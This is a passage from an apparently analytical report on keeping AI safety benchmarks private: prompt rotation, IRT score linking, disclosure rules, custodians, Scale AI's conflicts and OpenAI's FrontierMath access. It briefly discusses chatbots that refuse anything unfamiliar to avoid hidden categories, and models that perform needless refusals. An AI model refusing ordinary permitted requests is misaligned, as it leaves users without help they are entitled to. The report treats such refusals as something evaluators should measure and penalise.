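Here the repair removes about half of the unreported failures in the same category and almost none in the other category. With 400 prompts in each half, the difference between 3% and 11% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evaluator should hand over the whole random half, including the prompts the system passed. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of producing a violating answer on each run. Among the prompts that failed the first run, the failure rate would then drop from 100% to about 20% on the next, even if the developer had changed nothing. An evaluator who tracked only reported failures would mistake that drop for a repair.

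### When to replace prompts

Hidden prompts become less useful even without any report, as developers record them, learn from scores and build safer systems. In 2026 MLCommons began building a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System for AILuminate. It plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working, rather than on a fixed date. Signs that prompts need replacing include that they no longer separate safer systems from less safe ones, that scores are too high to leave room for improvement, and that the prompts' results have started to rise and fall together, so they add little information.

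Replacement prompts come from the reserve. After each change, MLCommons plans to recalculate the set's coverage of the twelve harm categories, its spread of difficulty and its variety of language. If the set is short of hard prompts about privacy, for example, MLCommons will request more of them in the next round of writing. Staff, volunteers from member organizations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists will write the new prompts, whereas contracted suppliers wrote the original ones.

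Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it. If one contributor's files leak, the evaluator can use these records to find and withdraw every prompt that person wrote.

A faulty prompt also needs replacing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistical patterns in models' results to find suspicious test items. One item asked why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer key ranked a reply that gave "brown rice" an invented slang meaning above one that identified the question as nonsense.

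The main reason to replace a withheld category is that developers have found out about it, and performance measurements can miss this. A prompt may still separate good systems from bad ones while one company is training on its topic. An evaluator should therefore also replace a category after events that may alert developers to it, such as a report to a developer, a leak or a news story about the same harm. Having many people write the benchmark adds to the problem, because everyone who contributes to a withheld category learns what it is.

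An evaluator should keep some of the prompts that all systems pass. These prompts don't help rank systems, but they can reveal when a new version is worse than the last. A small fixed set, reported separately, is enough for that.

### The BenchRisk longevity scores

MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a rating of how well benchmarks guard against misleading results, to show how quickly benchmarks lose value. It gives a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 across 26 benchmarks, compared with 75 for AILuminate. The scores come from *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), though the median of the paper's table is 5.5. The private version of ARC-AGI came second with 52, and AIR-Bench, whose prompts are public, scored 4.

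McGregor and colleagues listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions. They scored the severity of each failure and set its starting likelihood to 1. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove. For example, letting developers run a test without limit has a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand testing lowers the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

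The longevity score thus counts precautions and does not measure how long a benchmark stayed useful. McGregor and colleagues compared it with the pace of improvement on seven benchmarks, but called the sample far too small to draw conclusions from. Expert judgement also determines how many points each precaution is worth. AILuminate received the 0.56 points for restricting on-demand testing, although its public rules set no limit on official attempts.

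MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but some people have worked on both projects. McGregor and colleagues mark AILuminate as sharing an author with BenchRisk, and several of them also worked on MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. The difference between 5 and 75 is still informative, because most of the low-scoring benchmarks publish their test data and AILuminate does not. However, the score of 75 is not a forecast of how long AILuminate will remain useful.

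### Linking old and new sets

Replacing prompts makes scores hard to compare over time. If a system's pass rate falls from 93% to 91%, the system may have become less safe or the new prompts may be harder. Designers of school and licensing exams solve this problem with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker on the same scale. MLCommons also plans to use this method.

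In a safety test, "ability" means a system's tendency to give safe answers. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that a system with ability $\theta$ passes a prompt as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a$, its discrimination, is how sharply it separates systems just above that difficulty from those just below. When $\theta = b$, the system passes half the time.

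Suppose half of this year's prompts are new and half are shared with last year's test.

| System | Dropped prompts | Shared prompts | New prompts | Score on its own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tested last year | 96% | 90% | Not tested | 93.0% |
| B, tested this year | Not tested | 95% | 88% | 91.5% |

B has the lower score but did better on the prompts that both systems answered. For simplicity, let every prompt have $a = 1$, prompts within each group be equally hard, and the shared prompts have difficulty 0. A system's ability is then the log-odds of its pass rate on the shared prompts, which is $\ln(90/10) = 2.20$ for A and $\ln(95/5) = 2.94$ for B.

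A passed 96% of the dropped prompts, or log-odds of 3.18, so their difficulty is $2.20 - 3.18 = -0.98$. B passed 88% of the new prompts, or log-odds of 1.99, so their difficulty is $2.94 - 1.99 = 0.95$. The new prompts are therefore much harder than the ones they replaced. On last year's test, B would have passed about 98% of the dropped prompts and scored 96.5% overall, well ahead of A.

The shared prompts limit how accurate the link can be. With 200 shared prompts, the difference of 0.75 between the two abilities has a margin of error of about 0.8, so B's lead could still be due to chance. With 1,000, the margin falls to about 0.35. Safe systems fail few prompts, so each shared prompt gives little information about how the systems differ.

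Shared prompts are also the most likely to have leaked, because they have been in use longest. Suppose B is no safer than A and passes 95% of the shared prompts only because its developer trained it on them. The calculation would then wrongly show B as safer than A and make the new prompts look harder than they are. Evaluators can look for shared prompts that have become much easier than the others, but this check fails if all the shared prompts leaked at once.

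A panel of reference models avoids this problem. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, keep the difficulties of their existing items fixed and run the same nine models on new items to place those items on the old scale. An evaluator that ran open-weight models on its own computers could link two sets this way without sending any old prompts to a developer again. But the models must be good enough, because if they all fail a prompt that is moderately hard for the best commercial systems, their results can't show how hard it is.

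### The UK study of eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested these methods in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August. They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness.

Small tests often came close to the full results, so an evaluator with a limited reserve would expose far fewer prompts per test. On three of the benchmarks, about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, estimated scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The advantage shrank as tests grew, and with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The method also tends to choose the same informative prompts for similar models, so those would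 need replacing first.

The study also shows a problem with MLCommons' triggers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups, picked the 25 prompts that best separated the models in one group, and checked those prompts on the other. On HarmBench, the prompts kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination, and a statistical correction raised this to 76%. An evaluator with results from 20 or 30 systems could easily retire good prompts and keep poor ones by chance.

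All eight benchmarks were public, so the study did not test whether linking works when developers have seen only some of the prompts. It also found no single ability behind the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors together explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of needless refusals.

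### When a whole category changes

Linking is valid only if the old and new prompts measure the same thing. Two sets of prompts about weapons probably do, roughly. If an evaluator replaces prompts about manipulative selling with prompts about bad medical advice, the two sets have no prompts in common, and a system may protect well against one harm and badly against the other. A lower score could then result from harder prompts or weaker protection, and the formula can't distinguish between these explanations.

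Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, give evidence that this matters even within one benchmark. They used results from 81 models on HarmBench to predict answers they had set aside. Their best prediction error was 0.322 when they estimated a single ability for each model, and 0.255 when they estimated a separate ability for each of HarmBench's seven topics. Using three abilities based on the type of request (direct, embedded in a longer scenario, or asking for copyrighted text) gave an error of 0.258, so topic may not be the only reason a single scale fails. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by giving every category its own scale.

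A reference panel helps less with new categories than with new prompts. Testing nine known models can show that a new category is harder for them than the old one, but a commercial system may have received special training on one of the two topics, so the difference may not hold for that system.

The evaluator can keep scores more comparable over time by replacing one category at a time. Suppose there are four withheld categories, and a system's violation rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points. Replacing one category then changes the average by about $10\sqrt{2}/4 = 3.5$ points, even if the system stays the same. Replacing all four changes it by about 7 points. The evaluator should publish the trend for the categories that stayed and report each new one separately, without connecting old and new averages in one line on a graph.

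### Publishing retired material

Retired prompts can still serve as practice material, and outsiders can check them for errors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory put its new network attacks online after the 1999 evaluation. But Maple and colleagues treat every publication decision as irreversible, and MLCommons' description of its stewardship system gives no date for releasing old prompts.

An evaluator can publish a retired category's name, definition and results once developers have had time to repair the failure. It should hold back the prompts until it has finished any before-and-after comparison and no longer needs them to link scores between versions of the test. Before releasing them, it should also check that the remaining hidden prompts aren't too similar. Prompts by the same writers share patterns that a developer could learn, so the evaluator might publish a random sample and keep the rest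 secret.

Waiting for a repair before publishing a retired prompt doesn't work for every system. A developer can update a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. If a retired prompt reliably draws dangerous help from such a model, publishing the prompt remains risky for as long as people use the model. The evaluator should keep such prompts, and any whose text is itself harmful, permanently private but let approved reviewers inspect them.

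## What must stay public

An evaluator that hides something from developers also hides it from the buyers, regulators and researchers who rely on the results. These groups can do without the prompts, but they need to know what the test measures, what counts as a failure and why a score should predict anything about real use. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a general rule of keeping a test's content private and making its design public.

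### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues define content as the prompts, the answer key, the rule for comparing answers with the key, and the method for combining results into one score. They define design as the construct (the quality the test is meant to measure) and the evidence that scores reflect it. They want content hidden mainly because models memorize it, and they cite a 2023 observation that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

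Truong and colleagues cite the SAT, the American college admissions exam, as one precedent. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications, the reasons behind them and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Colleges can therefore judge whether the exam is useful without seeing the questions. Truong and colleagues think AI tests need even tighter secrecy, because students forget most questions, while a developer receives every question sent through its model's interface.

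NIST's tests of face recognition software avoid that problem. Vendors hand their software to NIST, which runs it on images they never see and often keeps those images secret even after the test. NIST publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of particular weaknesses. In 2019, for example, it published a study of how errors vary with race, age and sex, but did not release the images.

Neither precedent includes a hidden category. Students know that the SAT covers reading, writing and mathematics, and vendors know that NIST counts false matches and missed matches.

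Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring rules. Their definition places the rules under content, but they later say an evaluator should disclose scoring criteria. A safety evaluator can divide the rules as MLCommons does, publishing the written standard and keeping the grader secret.

### Whether a hidden category is content or design

A hidden category counts as content because it is a sample from all the harms a chatbot might cause, but it also counts as design because it determines what the test measures. How an evaluator should treat the category depends on the claim the evaluator publishes.

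Suppose the evaluator reports that a system gave violating answers to 16% of prompts across 12 hidden categories drawn at random from a reserve of 40. The claim is about unlisted harms in general, and each category is a sample of them, just as an SAT question is a sample of the skill being tested. Readers can interpret the result if they know the general standard, the number of categories and how the evaluator chose them.

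If an evaluator reports a score of 16% on a single hidden category, readers can't tell whether the failure is serious, disputed or trivial. The category is what the score measures, so the evaluator has to name it when publishing the score. If the evaluator wants to keep the category secret for reuse, it should withhold both the name and the score.

An evaluator can publish some evidence of validity before disclosing the secret categories. It can report how often independent readers agreed on which answers break the standard, and how often the grader made mistakes on hidden material. Publishing these rates also partly answers the objection that secret categories deny developers fair notice.

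### A model with two harms

Economists have studied when uncertainty about a scoring rule improves behaviour. In a small example, a developer has 100 days to work on two harms, A and B. Each day on A adds 1.1 points of protection and each day on B adds 1 point, perhaps because the developer has better data on A. The evaluator doesn't know about this difference. The developer values a score of $s$ at $\sqrt{s}$, so losing points matters more to it than gaining the same number.

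If the evaluator announces that both harms count equally, the score is the average of the two levels of protection. Each day of work on harm A raises the score by 0.55 points and each day on harm B raises it by 0.5, so the developer spends all 100 days on A.

Now suppose the evaluator announces that only one harm will count, and that it will toss a coin to choose after the developer has finished. With $x$ days on A, the developer maximizes

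$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1.1x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100-x}$$

The maximum is where $x/(100-x) = 1.1$, or about 52 days on A and 48 on B.

If the evaluator tosses the coin before the work starts and tries to keep the result secret, the result could leak. If one developer learns that B will count, it spends all its time on B. The table compares these cases with a fourth, in which the evaluator announces that the score will be the lower of the two levels of protection.

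| Rule | Protection against A | Protection against B | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally, announced | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55 |
| Coin toss after the work | 57.6 | 47.6 | 105.2 | 57.6 or 47.6 |
| Early toss picks B, developer with the leak | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Early toss picks B, developer without it | 57.6 | 47.6 | 105.2 | 47.6 |
| Lower level counts, announced | 52.4 | 52.4 | 104.8 | 52.4 |

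The leak does more damage than an open test would. The developer that knew the answer scores twice as high as its rival, although its product gives no protection against A. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the category only after the developer has fixed the version to be tested.

Openness also does better in several other conditions. If the public cares only about total protection, the announced equal weights give 110 points, against 105.2 with the coin toss. The coin toss has no effect on a developer that cares only about its average score, which would still spend every day on A. It also does little for B if the developer strongly prefers A. If a day on A were worth three points, the developer would spend 75 days on A even with the coin toss.

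Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer reached similar conditions with a fuller model in 2018. They compared opaque and transparent rules for paying a worker who does two tasks. Under the transparent rules, pay rises in proportion to measured performance. Opaque rules are more likely to work better when the employer needs effort on both tasks, the worker dislikes risk and has only a weak private preference between the tasks, and errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated.

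The last row of the table suggests that secrecy is often unnecessary for listed harms. If an evaluator can name and test every harm it cares about, it can announce that the category with the worst result will decide the grade, and the developer will balance its work across categories with no luck involved. An evaluator can't do this for unlisted harms, because announcing them would add them to the list.

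Truong and colleagues review other models in which secrecy backfires. In one, hiding a rule leads to worse decisions when the rule's author doesn't know what people think it is. Developers who guess a hidden category wrongly could similarly spend months working on a harm that nobody tests. In another, groups that pool information work out a hidden rule sooner than others. Large AI companies would probably have that advantage over small ones because they run many tests and hire former evaluators.

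### The dispute over bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued about this trade-off for more than a decade. Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and since 2020 that estimate has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed has usually published the scenario in February and applied it to the assets banks held on the previous 31 December. Like the late coin toss, this timing kept banks from rearranging their assets to suit a scenario they had not seen.

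But the Fed reuses its models for estimating losses under a scenario every year, and for a long time it published only partial descriptions of them. It feared that banks with the full models would buy assets that looked safe in the models but weren't, all buy the same ones, and neglect their own models.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams point out that although revealing the model lets banks game it, banks that don't know the model may avoid useful investments for fear of failing. A regulator can reduce this caution by making the test easier, but some disclosure can still be the better policy, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would do limited damage.

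A developer afraid of a hidden category could make its chatbot refuse anything unfamiliar. Secret harmless requests would expose this, but the developer has to know that the evaluator will penalize needless refusals. The evaluator should therefore publish how it scores responses to harmless requests.

In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed. They argued that its stress-test models and scenarios amount to binding rules, so the law requires public comment on them. The Fed had announced plans for more openness the day before. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments on major changes and on each year's scenarios. Governor Michael Barr, formerly the Fed's head of bank supervision, opposed the proposal and warned that it would weaken the test. In February 2026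 the Fed decided to keep existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models.

The banks' argument is strong because the results have legal force. A chatbot's developer may lose some customers over a low grade on a voluntary benchmark, but the grade doesn't oblige the company to do anything. If a regulator made a benchmark grade a condition of sale, developers could reasonably demand the same chance to comment on its scoring rules.

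### The unpublished US framework for frontier models

The US government has kept secret both the tests for AI models and the rules for reviewing them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release and let chosen "trusted partners" use them early.

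The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded. Both accounts can be right if only a few small companies were invited.

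The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but clearly defines neither term. Open models are exempt. During the government's review, a developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. A month later, industry sources told Axios that they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review a model or how to define a covered one. Publishing the framework would not by itself fix rules this vague, but it would let outsiders point out the gaps.

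Developers also have reason to take a voluntary framework seriously. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's June order on Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply.

### The lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce key documents.

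The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the government's letter, describes 30 records totaling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners.

The government argued that releasing the framework could cause grave damage to national security, and cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information. It also claimed protection for presidential communications and internal deliberations. For the messages about trusted partners, it argued that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

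The national security exemption applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the text since then, or part of it may have been classified all along. The customer-list argument is more persuasive, but it supports withholding only the partners' names, not the criteria for choosing them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November.

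On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It is unclear whether the accord builds on the August framework.

The public may also be losing access to test results. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models. CAISI is part of NIST, whose face recognition tests Truong and colleagues cite as an example of rigorous public reporting.

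### What critics propose

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. One of the two groups leading them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had earlier compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies it applies to can read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to the closed process because he fears it will become an arbitrary and burdensome form of licensing.

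The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a more detailed proposal. It would keep the benchmarks classified but have federally funded research centres assess them, because the director of the National Security Agency currently helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but the extra assessment would take time.

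### Secret test items and secret criteria

Protect Democracy makes a similar distinction in its complaint. It asks for the framework's text, its participants, the terms on which they take part and the criteria for access, but not for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for covered models. Without this information, the organization argues, Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review it, participants can't know what the government expects, and excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded.

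These objections don't apply to secret test items. A developer can work towards a chatbot that never helps anyone hurt others without seeing the test prompts, and such a chatbot will pass a secret set of prompts about violence. If the criteria are secret, however, a developer can do careful work and still have no way of knowing whether it has met them. To decide whether something can be kept secret, an evaluator can ask whether a conscientious developer could comply without knowing it.

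A hidden category counts as a test item only if it applies a general standard that the evaluator has already published. A secret ban on automated credit decisions would not qualify, because the ban would itself be a secret criterion.

It is harder to decide whether the classified threshold for covered models should be public. If it were, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials. But a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for a delay of up to 30 days. Under the order, agencies may share the threshold with developers and researchers where appropriate, which helps the companies they choose to tell. An agency could instead promise to tell every developer early whether its own model is covered, with a general reason, and keep the threshold secret.

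### The case for full openness

HELM, the family of Stanford benchmarks that includes HELM Safety, shows how open a benchmark can be. Its original version covered 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, and Stanford publishes the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring code. The medical version, however, withholds some items to protect patients' confidentiality.

Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can hide bias and favours whoever has privileged access to it. It can also hide errors. Golchin and Wetter could show that most of AdvBench's prompts were near-duplicates only because AdvBench is public. A secret test with the same flaw could stay in use for years, and the few people able to notice would mostly work for the organization that built it.

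A public test can also improve safety sooner, because every developer can start working on a new category as soon as the evaluator lists it. When a failure is already hurting people, this is a decisive reason to publish its category.

Advocates would deal with contamination by constantly adding new tests. A new test is informative mainly because developers have not seen it before its release, so this approach is rotation with a very short period of secrecy, and it requires new prompts for every round. It also does not measure unlisted harms after the first day, unless each new test covers a new kind of harm.

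### The case for full secrecy

Supporters of full secrecy point out that models can learn almost anything developers train them on, including examples written from a category's definition. Published specifications, sample answers and scoring rules all make such examples easier to write. For some weapons tests, even a description of what the evaluator looks for could help an attacker. Real attacks and accidents also don't follow a published list, so a test without one is closer to what a safeguard will face in use.

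The Fed's worry about banks buying the same assets strengthens the argument. If all developers prepare for one public list, their products may have the same gaps, and a harm missing from the list could affect nearly every chatbot at once.

However, outsiders can't distinguish a careful secret test from a careless one, or from one that favours a friend of the evaluator. Full secrecy also loses most of the test's good effect on developers' behaviour. In the example with two harms, the developer worked on both because the evaluator had announced the coin toss. A developer that doesn't know hidden categories exist has no reason to prepare for them, and one without a general standard can't tell what to prepare for.

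The arguments for secrecy justify hiding prompts, graders and the names of categories still in use. They are much weaker for hiding the general standard, the method of choosing categories and the rules for reporting results, because developers can't learn from these what to train on.

### What to publish, delay and withhold

Delayed publication needs a date, or it can turn into permanent secrecy. An evaluator could promise to name every hidden category within two years of first using it, even if it hasn't found a replacement.

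The evaluator can also show that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before the test, it publishes a hash of the file listing its hidden categories, and later it releases the file so that anyone can check the match. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise a developer could find a hidden category by hashing each of AIR-Bench's 314 risks until one matched. If the evaluator draws categories only after a developer has fixed its version, the file should list the whole reserve and the method of drawing from it. If the evaluator uses a separate file for each category, it can reveal one category without revealing the rest.

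| Material | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General standard and listed categories, with definitions | Before the test | Developers need to know what the evaluator expects |
| Number of hidden categories, how the evaluator chooses them and how they affect the grade | Before the test | Developers prepare for unlisted harms only if they know these count |
| Rules for submissions, harmless requests and reporting failures | Before the test | The evaluator can't adjust them to suit a particular company |
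| Hashes of the hidden categories | Before the test | Outsiders can check later that nothing changed |
| The evaluator's funding and ties to developers | Before the test | Readers can judge conflicts of interest |
| Version tested, number of attempts, scores and margins of error | With the results | Readers can judge how much luck was involved |
| Pooled score on hidden categories, needless refusals and grader error rates | With the results | Readers can interpret the score without learning the categories |
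| Name, definition and results of each hidden category | After developers have had time to repair failures, and by the promised date | Outsiders can check whether the category was a fair application of the standard |
| Sample of retired prompts | After the evaluator has finished comparing versions | Researchers can look for errors |
| Unused prompts and categories | Not while they remain in reserve | Publication would end their use as a secret test |
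| Grader software and its training data | Not while the grader is in use | A developer could use a copy as a filter |
| Prompts that are harmful in themselves or reliably draw dangerous help from open models | Never, though approved reviewers may inspect them | Developers can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded |

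## Who holds the secret and who checks the holder

Someone has to keep the prompts and categories that an evaluator doesn't publish. This custodian could leak them by accident, sell them, or choose ones that favour a particular company, and readers who see only the final score would not notice.

### Five possible custodians

An evaluator can keep its own secrets, as MLCommons does, or leave them with another organization.

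| Custodian | Who pays | Who can see the material | What it could gain by favouring someone | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own separate team | The developer | The team, and any manager who can overrule it | Better scores for the company's product | OpenAI's in-house safety evaluations |
| Commercial evaluator | Customers, often including the companies under test | Employees and contractors, who may also produce training data | Repeat business | Scale AI |
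| Industry consortium | Members, including developers | Staff, suppliers and approved volunteers | Members' fees and cooperation | MLCommons |
| Nonprofit auditor | Mainly foundations and other donors | A small staff | Continued access to models, and jobs for its staff | METR |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials, and sometimes security agencies | Success for the country's own AI companies | UK AI Security Institute |

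A developer's own team never has to send a prompt outside the company, and it can build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI does. But it works for the people who would lose most from a bad score. Even if the team reports directly to the board, outsiders can't check that it keeps its material from the engineers who train the model. The team is well placed to find faults before release, but the public has little reason to rely on its scores.

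MLCommons has the US tax status of a trade association, and its members include companies whose products it grades. It plans to let volunteers from its members write prompts. This poses little risk for the published categories, because each volunteer would know only a few of the 12,000 hidden prompts. But a volunteer who helped with a withheld category would know what it was, and might work for a company under test. MLCommons would have to leave those categories to its staff and to specialists without ties to a developer.

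METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, says it takes no money from the companies that build them (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it depends on them for access. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026 and also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). An evaluator in that position may fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

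A government institute can use public money and secure facilities, and NIST has kept face images secret from vendors for years. But a government may want its country's companies to look good, or may order an institute to stop publishing, as the American government has reportedly done with CAISI.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Anthropic chooses its own. If every tested company paid into a common fund, nonprofits and commercial evaluators would face much less pressure.

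The number of people who can see a withheld category matters most, because one careless sentence can reveal it. The safest custodian would be a nonprofit or government institute with a small staff and money from such a fund. A larger and less independent custodian is acceptable for hidden prompts on listed harms.

### Scale AI sells training data and ranks models

Scale AI pays people to write and grade examples that developers use to train their models. In May 2024 it also launched the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on private tests that it described as impossible to game. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) describes the safeguards. A developer could record the prompts when Scale first tests one of the developer's models, so by default that developer's later models can't join the same leaderboard. Scale may make an exception for a major launch,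 but it greys out the entry and notes the risk. Scale also planned to have outside organizations review its work, and Truong and colleagues later listed that review as still planned.

These rules deal with developers who copy prompts, but not with Scale's own interests. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, show a Scale web page that lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers while Scale ranks both companies' models. They point out that such a company has an incentive to write tests on which its customers do well. It could also favour them by accident if the same people write training examples and grade test answers, since they may prefer models that have learned their style.

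Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental kind of bias with two imaginary data companies. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other, and each answered 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, had both copies respond to 805 new queries, and asked GPT-4o and Claude which response to each query was better.

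| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

The choice of judge moved the first model's rating by 44 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges evaluate. But both figures come from the same disagreement over 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The judges disagree in the direction one would expect from bias, but the experiment can't show which of them is biased. If the second model really is better, only GPT-4o may have been biased.

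The evidence about Scale is weaker still. Bansal and Maini used language models in place of human annotators, and they report no such effect in the actual SEAL rankings. Maini also works at DatologyAI, another data company.

Scale's position became more awkward in June 2025, a year after the launch, when Meta, which also develops language models, bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had already begun to reduce its work with Scale and was phasing it out. Meta's shares carry no votes (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote on Scale's behalf that the company remained independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege,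 said that Meta would get no preferential access (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

Those promises would cover files of hidden prompts, but outsiders can't check whether they are kept, and employees who move to Meta take what they remember with them. The leaderboards have continued, and governments still work with the company. In November 2026, for example, Scale and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a test of 19 models on Singaporean law (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

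Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish their financial interests, and they point to the barriers that financial firms must keep between divisions whose interests conflict. They also call for separating the organizations that help train models from those that test them. Disclosure and an internal barrier may be enough for ordinary hidden prompts, but a withheld category needs full separation, so a company that sells safety training data should not hold one. Suppose a data company's writers draft secret prompts about manipulative selling, and a customer then orders training examples on consumer protection. If the same writers take the order, they can hardly avoid using what they know.

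### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, tests ability rather than safety, but it is a well-documented case of a developer having access to a test that many people believed was private. The research organization Epoch AI built it. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that, under the contract, OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of them and their solutions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

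Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company. It had asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. That day Epoch released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention who owned the problems or who could read them. OpenAI meanwhile reported that, in its own testing, o3 had solved about 25% of the problems.

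Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editors. Early in 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organization had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

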